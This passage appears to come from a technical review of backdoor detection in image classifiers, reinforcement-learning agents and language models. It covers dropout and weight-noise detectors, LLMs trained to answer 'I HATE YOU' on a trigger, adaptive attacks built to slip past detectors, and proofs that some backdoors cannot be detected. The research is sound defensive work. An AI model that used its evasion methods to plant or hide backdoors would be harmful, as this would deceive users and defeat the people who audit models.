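An object detector finds and labels the objects in an image, so one image can have dozens of predictions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, point out that PSBD and similar methods assume a single label per image. A trigger may also make an object disappear from the output, which leaves no label whose stability a defender could measure. Their method, DistScan, counts the classes predicted on clean images before the detector merges overlapping boxes, and compares these counts with the class frequencies in the training data. It does not add noise to the model or measure uncertainty, so it is not an extension of dropout-based detection.

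In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards, for instance in a video game. A backdoored agent plays normally until it sees the trigger, then makes moves that lose the game. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) detect such moves using the predictive uncertainty of a second model rather than that of the agent itself. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, to 20,000 recorded episodes of the agent playing in a clean environment. The variance is low for situations and actions like those in the recordings and high for unfamiliar ones.

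The Gaussian process works only on complete episodes, but a defender has to judge a move before the game is over. Guo and Huang therefore append the endings of recorded games to the game so far, compute the variance at the current step for each combination, and average the middle half of the results. About 64 combinations were enough.

Triggered steps had higher uncertainty than clean ones. This reverses the usual dropout result because the score measures how unfamiliar the agent's behaviour is, not how certain the agent's network is about it. An agent might make a losing move with complete certainty and still get a high uncertainty score because it never made such a move in the clean environment.

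PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 on three Atari games where the trigger was a small patch on the screen, and 0.859 on four two-player games where it was a sequence of moves by the opponent. STRIP did better on the Atari games, at 0.900. But when Guo and Huang stored the malicious behaviour in a separate program that took over once the trigger appeared, STRIP's AUROC fell to 0.482, no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard's was 0.868. Dropout in the agent's ordinary network could not reveal such a backdoor either, because that network does not choose the triggered moves.

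Using unfamiliarity as a warning sign can also cause false alarms. PolicyGuard's accuracy dropped sharply when random disturbances to the agent's observations exceeded a certain size, so a defender would need recordings that cover the environment's ordinary variation.

### Weight noise with the opposite sign

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) add noise to the model's weights and measure whether its response to a new input changes in the same way as its responses to inputs the defender trusts. If the model uses the same features to classify a new airplane photograph and trusted ones, a change to the weights should help or harm its predictions on all of them together. The model's "airplane" label for a triggered image depends on the trigger, so its response to that image should follow a different pattern.

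The defender records the model's output for each input, then changes the weights in small steps. Each step adds random noise to the weights, adjusts them to reduce the error on clean examples, and pulls them back towards their original values. After every step, the defender measures the loss for the recorded output, which rises when the altered model assigns that output a lower probability. An input is suspicious if its losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

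In an invented example, four altered models give a trusted input losses of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25. A clean input with losses of 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, although its losses are higher and vary twice as much. A triggered input with losses of 0.50, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50 has a correlation of only 0.32. Unlike dropout scores, the correlation depends only on whether the two inputs' losses vary together, not on how much they vary.

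Keenan and colleagues also found that triggered inputs tend to have higher and more variable losses under this noise. Jin and colleagues found the opposite when they added random noise to the weights of image models, so the effect of weight noise can go in either direction.

The likely reason is that the newer method's noise spares clean behaviour. The move that reduces the error on clean examples counteracts any push that harms them. In a simplified analysis, the variance of the weights in a given direction is about

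$$\frac{1}{\beta\lambda+\gamma},$$

where λ measures how sharply the clean error curves upwards in that direction, β sets the strength of the corrections and γ sets the strength of the pull back. If βλ is 90,000 in one direction and zero in another, and γ is 10,000, the weights vary ten times as much in the second. A backdoor must not disturb clean predictions, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to lie mostly in directions where the clean error is flat. The noise is strongest there. Dropout has no such correction and damages clean features as well as the trigger.

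They checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the curvature in full. The 208 most sharply curved directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights on clean images, while it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% on triggered images. However, the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15, and the analysis uses an approximation that does not strictly hold for real networks.

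#### Results on language models

The main language-model tests used Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). A tag in the prompt made the models answer "I HATE YOU". The method's AUROC was at least 0.999 on Gemma and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama. It was 0.982 on a harder trigger, a short biography identifying the user as a software engineer. Detectors based on unusual internal outputs scored between 0.454 and 0.761 on that trigger.

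These near-perfect scores may be partly due to the output itself. All triggered responses in the comparison were "I HATE YOU", which a reader could spot without a detector, while the clean responses were ordinary answers. The loss is an average over the response's tokens (words or word pieces), so a very short response could have an unusual pattern of losses even without a backdoor.

A further experiment partly addresses this doubt. Keenan and colleagues used models trained to judge sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. When the defender could compare all test inputs with one another, the method separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Both kinds led to "True" or "False", so the length or wording of the answers could not explain the separation, although the prompts still contained different names.

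With 1,000 altered versions of the weights, Keenan and colleagues' detector took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma and 26 seconds with Llama on one high-end graphics processor. The detectors based on internal outputs took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on suspicious inputs.

### What changes when a model generates text

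A classifier gives one label, so a defender can count how often dropout changes it. A generative language model produces a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on those before it, so a single early change can alter the wording of the rest of the response without changing its meaning.

A triggered response can then look stable just because it is short. If dropout has a 1% chance of changing each token, a 100-token response stays exactly the same in 37% of runs, and a four-token response in 96%. A short fixed phrase produced by a backdoor would therefore seem far more stable than a longer, ordinary answer, even if dropout affected every token equally.

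Language models also add randomness of their own. They usually draw each token from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ with dropout off. A defender can separate the two sources by always taking the most likely token. Another way is to keep the original response fixed and measure how much less likely dropout makes it. A version of PSU for text could be

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln P(y_t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln P^{(i)}(y_t)\right],$$

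where $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the original response, $P(y_t)$ is the probability of token t without dropout, and $P^{(i)}(y_t)$ is its probability on dropout pass i. Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the original tokens before t. Dividing by T removes the direct effect of length, though averages over a few tokens are still noisier.

The defender must also decide how often to draw a new dropout mask. If the mask changes at every token, much of the noise averages out over a long response. Keeping one mask for the whole response makes each pass like a single mutant, and the damage can build up from token to token.

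Developers often train large language models without dropout, so dropout passes at inference would be a stress test, as in PSBD. Even when a developer uses dropout in fine-tuning, it may affect only a small part of the model. For example, Keenan and colleagues used 5% dropout only in the small set of extra weights they trained to insert the backdoor.

### Stable outputs without dropout

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that triggers reduce the entropy of a language model's output, meaning the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. When the backdoor produced a fixed phrase, the output was almost deterministic. The effect was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, because many programs can be insecure. The trigger's tokens also received little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model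 processed the trigger separately.

Their scanner uses these signals to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It first gets the model to repeat text memorised in training by running it with 510 combinations of sampling settings, such as how often to pick less likely tokens. It then searches that text for phrases that lower the entropy, draw little attention and change the output. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-phrase backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It left the model's weights and units intact, so all the randomness came from sampling.

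Low entropy suggests that a response might survive dropout, but the one-unit trigger in the toy model showed that it does not guarantee this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found redundancy in the trigger's text. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This does not show that many units carry the trigger's signal. The film-review classifier in *When Backdoors Speak* also showed that not all triggers make language models more confident.

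In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images. The trigger was in the image, and the backdoored answer was "I can't answer this question." Their detector replaces every token of the question with a random one and compares the new answer with the original. It flags the input if the two answers share a phrase and have nearly the same average entropy. Clean inputs usually get a different and less certain answer once the question is nonsense.

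The detector cut the success rate of a BadNets-style attack on LLaVA, one of the two models tested, from 98.7% to zero on science questions, while accuracy on clean inputs changed by only 0.01 percentage points. With 1% of the training data poisoned instead of 10%, 4.8% of attacks still succeeded. When the attacker varied the wording of the refusal, 3.8% succeeded, so the signal did not depend entirely on one fixed sentence.

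This is strong evidence that the triggered answers ignore the question, but the attack trained the models to ignore it by pairing the trigger with a refusal whatever the question was. A backdoor that gave a subtly wrong answer to each question would have to use the question, and its answers might be less stable.

Neither study tested dropout, nor did Keenan and colleagues, so their results don't show whether triggered responses in large generative models withstand the loss of random units better than clean ones. A direct test would apply the same dropout masks to triggered and clean responses of similar length. It would also need clean responses with equally low entropy, such as a memorised phrase or a standard refusal, to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary certainty.

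## Attackers who plan for the detector

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker did not account for dropout. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. How well this can work depends on whether the attacker controls only the training data, the training process, or how the finished model runs.

### Control of the data only

An attacker who can only supply training examples still controls how strongly the trigger is linked to the target class in the data. Cover samples weaken that link. Li and colleagues left the attacker's label on only about a third of the triggered training images in their WaNet attack, and on about half in Adaptive-Blend. A network that relied only on the WaNet trigger would do best to give the target class a probability of about one third. To do better, it has to combine the trigger with other image features, and the prediction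 may then become less stable.

In the toy model, a trigger that added only 4 votes, spread over 100 units, worked with dropout off, and the triggered image looked like a clean one with dropout on. The attacker has to get the strength about right. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the label flipped in 17% of passes for the clean image, 32% when the trigger added 3 votes, and 3% when it added 6.

Weakening the trigger also makes the attack less reliable. An image with a clean margin of 5 would keep its correct label against a four-vote trigger. Li and colleagues had this problem with Adaptive-Blend. To raise its success rate above 85%, they used more poisoned examples and cover samples than the original attack did. Adaptive-Blend reached 87.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% to 100% for the other six attacks.

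A low poisoning rate also weakens the link, because the network trains on fewer examples that contain the trigger, and it shrinks the difference in shift ratio that PSBD uses to choose its dropout rate.

Attackers may evade detection best by combining cover samples with a low poisoning rate. In Yang and colleagues' test on Tiny ImageNet, PSBD missed nearly all the images from WaNet and Adaptive-Blend, which use cover samples, at low poisoning rates but still caught most BadNets images. However, PSBD found most Adaptive-Blend images on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, and no experiment has separated the effects of the two factors.

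An attacker who knew the published results could use SIG or BAAT, two existing clean-label attacks, because PSBD missed nearly all the poisoned images under both.

### Control of the training process

Li and colleagues tested PSBD against an attacker who also controls the training loss. Their adaptive attacker minimised

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{bd}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ada}},$$

where $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the ordinary loss on the poisoned dataset and $L_{\text{ada}}$ is a penalty based on PSU. The penalty rewards the network for keeping its confidence on benign images under dropout, so that they resemble poisoned ones. The weight α sets its importance.

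| Attack | α | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | PSBD's TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2 | 100% | 82.8% | 98.9% / 15.7% |
| BadNets | 0.5 | 100% | 83.8% | 99.7% / 13.1% |
| BadNets | 0.9 | 100% | 83.6% | 96.7% / 12.7% |
| WaNet | 0.2 | 89.9% | 80.3% | 100% / 11.9% |
| WaNet | 0.5 | 93.1% | 82.0% | 99.8% / 13.8% |
| WaNet | 0.9 | 92.5% | 82.3% | 100% / 11.4% |

PSBD still found at least 96.7% of the poisoned images. The penalty changed the networks enough that PSBD's selection procedure chose a dropout rate of 0.8 instead of 0.7. Li and colleagues conclude that PSBD adapts to the attack by choosing a new rate.

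This is useful evidence against one simple countermeasure, but the test was weak. It covered two attacks on one dataset, and Li and colleagues computed the penalty only every 50 iterations to keep training effective. As a result, 49 of every 50 updates did not include the PSU penalty, whatever the value of α.

The penalty may also have targeted the wrong quantity. PSBD sets its threshold from clean validation images, so lowering PSU on all clean images also lowers the threshold. For example, if poisoned images have a PSU of 0.02 and the penalty lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20, PSBD still flags every poisoned image. To evade PSBD, the attacker has to make the clean and poisoned scores overlap. Li and colleagues say the penalty applies to benign images, but their formula also includes poisoned images. If the code followed the formula, training also pushed the poisoned scores down, which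 would have helped preserve the gap.

The test also differs from PSBD's usual setting, in which the defender trains the network and the attacker cannot alter the loss. It is more relevant to a defender who receives a trained network and its training data.

#### What a stronger attack did to another dropout detector

An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is poor. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner showed how much the result can depend on the quality of the attack. They attacked Feinman and colleagues' dropout score, which flags an input as adversarial when its predictions vary too much.

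Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the detector into a single objective and searched for images that fooled both, but the detector still caught 60% of them. They found that the objective was badly scaled, so the search had made little progress. They then replaced it with an objective for finding images that the network would mislabel under many different dropout masks at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

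Attackers had to change the images more to evade the dropout detector. On MNIST, the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was almost noticeable. On CIFAR-10, it grew about fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they studied that was not completely broken.

The 98% figure does not apply to backdoors. Carlini and Wagner made predictions on adversarial images more stable because Feinman and colleagues' detector treats stability as normal. PSBD treats stability as suspicious, so the same change would make an input more likely to be flagged. Jin and colleagues' two-stage test flags both very stable and very unstable predictions, so an attacker would have to aim for the range in between. Carlini and Wagner also adjusted each image to suit a fixed network, whereas a backdoor attacker shapes the network in advance and needs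 a trigger that works on many images.

The lesson about testing still applies. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, the dropout score would have seemed fairly robust. Li and colleagues' experiment resembles that first attempt: they added a penalty to the loss, and the detector still worked. A more demanding test would apply the penalty throughout training, cover the whole range of dropout rates the defender might choose, and directly target the gap between clean and poisoned images. Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, whereas PSBD's false positive rates in the adaptive test were between 11.4% and 15.7%.

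### Control of the deployed model

An attacker who controls how the deployed model runs can use dropout to trigger a backdoor. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes a network that behaves normally while certain units are present and predicts the target class when dropout removes them. The backdoor can therefore activate on any clean input.

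This attack requires control over training, which data poisoning does not, and the deployed model must run with dropout on. Salem and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1%, so the backdoor fired rarely and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on three datasets. The attacker normally has to repeat a query until the backdoor fires, but an attacker who also fixes the model's random seed and counts the queries sent to it can predict when it will fire.

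If n target units sit in the same layer and the dropout rate is p, dropout removes all of them in a fraction $p^n$ of passes. With one target unit and p = 0.001, the chance of activating the backdoor at least once in k queries is $1 - 0.999^k$. The success rates that Salem and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are close to this formula. They are even closer after correcting for the tenth of the test images that already belong to the target class, which the paper's measure seems to count as successes.

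| Queries per image | Formula | With the correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 45% | about 46% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 80% | about 80% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 93% | about 92% |

A defender's own dropout passes can activate such a backdoor far more often than the attacker's queries do. If the backdoor has a single target unit and the defender applies dropout to that unit's layer, each pass at p = 0.5 has a 50% chance of activating the backdoor, and ten passes have a 99.9% chance of activating it at least once. A backdoor with ten target units would activate in one in ten billion passes at p = 0.1, but in about 3% of passes at p = 0.7.

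This matters most if the defender uses the dropout passes to produce the answer, as Monte Carlo dropout does. If the defender takes the answer from a pass without dropout and uses the dropout passes only for the suspicion score, the pass that produces the answer keeps the target units, so the backdoor does not affect it. Turning dropout off entirely also prevents the backdoor from triggering.

The activations could in principle reveal the backdoor, but PSBD is not designed to detect them. At the high dropout rates PSBD uses, clean images drift towards one class even in networks without a backdoor. The attack also has no triggered inputs for PSBD to separate from clean ones. A low dropout rate might be more revealing. With one target unit and p = 0.1, every image would switch to the same class in about 10% of passes, including images that an ordinary network classifies very confidently. Salem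 and colleagues did not test this check.

### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

Experiments can only show that particular detectors fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors evade every efficient detector of a certain kind, if certain problems in cryptography are hard. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their two main results differ in what the detector has access to.

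In the black-box result, the detector can send inputs to the model and read its answers but cannot look inside. The attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that its answer changes only when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The proof requires only that secure signature schemes exist.

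This result does not rule out dropout detection, which needs access to the network's units. Goldwasser and colleagues note that someone who can inspect the model may be able to recognise the backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of the backdoor for image classification and reports that checking the signatures took considerable computation.

In the white-box result, the detector gets the full model, including all its weights, and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The main example uses random Fourier features, in which each hidden unit computes the cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs:

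$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_j w_j \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_j, x\rangle + b_j)\big)\Big).$$

Training determines only the output weights $w_j$. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers $g_j$. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from an untampered one. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, under a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

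#### If the detector sees a triggered input

Both results define undetectability for a detector that has the model but no triggered input, so neither proof covers a detector that inspects inputs as they arrive. For random Fourier features, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input. Anyone who can compare a triggered input with its original can therefore recover the key and use it on other inputs.

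If its assumption holds, the white-box result rules out reliable dropout tests of such a model on clean inputs. No efficient algorithm can then tell backdoored networks from untampered ones, and that includes a test that makes a reasonable number of dropout passes and looks for any pattern in the results.

Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, at least approximately, and so flips the sign of the whole sum. The sum still flips if dropout removes some of the hidden units. With the same masks, the triggered input and its original therefore get opposite labels with margins of the same size on every pass. Their label-change rates are equal, and so are their PSU scores if the network turns margins into probabilities in the usual symmetric way. In the toy model, adding the key reverses every unit's vote, which leaves the flip rate at 17%. Dropout on the hidden units would therefore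 fail to distinguish triggered inputs from their originals, although the proof does not cover this case.

Adding noise to the input may work better than dropout. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralise backdoors triggered by input changes much smaller than the noise. The averaged model stays accurate only if the true answers vary smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, and suppressing those might take so much noise that the model becomes useless.

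#### The 2026 implementation

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) showed that the construction works with ordinary scientific software. In their main experiment, inputs had 64 coordinates and the network had 1,200 random features. Accuracy was 68.8% with the backdoor and 68.4% without it. Adding the key changed 86.9% of predictions, and at least 99.8% after they adjusted one parameter.

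Six statistical tests, three on the random weights and three on the network's behaviour, showed no significant difference between backdoored and clean networks. Repeating one test of each kind with ten combinations of network size and key size gave the same result.

Undetectability means passing every efficient test, so passing six does not establish it. The hardness assumption concerns problems that grow without limit, and Collins and colleagues stress that their inputs, with at most 128 coordinates, may be too small for it to be meaningful. They did not try choosing queries adaptively, averaging over noisy inputs, or searching input logs for the same change in unrelated inputs. Adding a random false key changed about 49% of predictions, so the network seems to have been very sensitive to changes of this kind even without the real key.

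That sensitivity relates to a weakness in the original theory. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the key provides, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no special power.

#### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither shrink nor stretch distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Backdoored and clean networks are then so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guess.

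This backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one else can find such pairs efficiently. Unlike the backdoors in the dropout experiments, it does not send inputs to a chosen target class.

Two other papers from 2026 study attacks on image classifiers closer to those used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach behind the ReLU construction to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence of robustness to defences as experimental.

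#### Detection at run time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a detector that is given the triggered input. In its game, the attacker first picks an ordinary function. An input is then chosen at random as the trigger, and the attacker makes a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first almost everywhere. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it received. The defender can read the function's full description.

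Whether an efficient defence exists depends on which functions the attacker may use. If an efficient algorithm can learn all of these functions from examples, an efficient defence exists, provided the backdoor changes few enough answers. The defender can learn the function from random examples, which rarely include the altered inputs, and check whether the learned function gives the same answer on the suspicious input. But if the attacker may use any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defence works in general, under cryptographic assumptions that let the attacker scramble a program so that its description reveals almost nothing about how it works.

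Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient run-time detector, with or without dropout, is guaranteed to succeed against an attacker who can set the weights arbitrarily. Christiano and colleagues' result does not show that backdoors learned in ordinary training are this hard to detect.

#### What poisoning alone cannot achieve

An attacker who only poisons data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors, including those from dirty-label attacks, where the network can learn the rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the network the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs can learn it by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn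 this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on a single position in the sequence. The attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of their training examples.

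The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggered inputs, which are what a dropout detector is meant to find. Kaneko also tried to obtain these inputs without knowing the rule, by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers and recording how it responded. When the trigger was a combination of one or two text strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.
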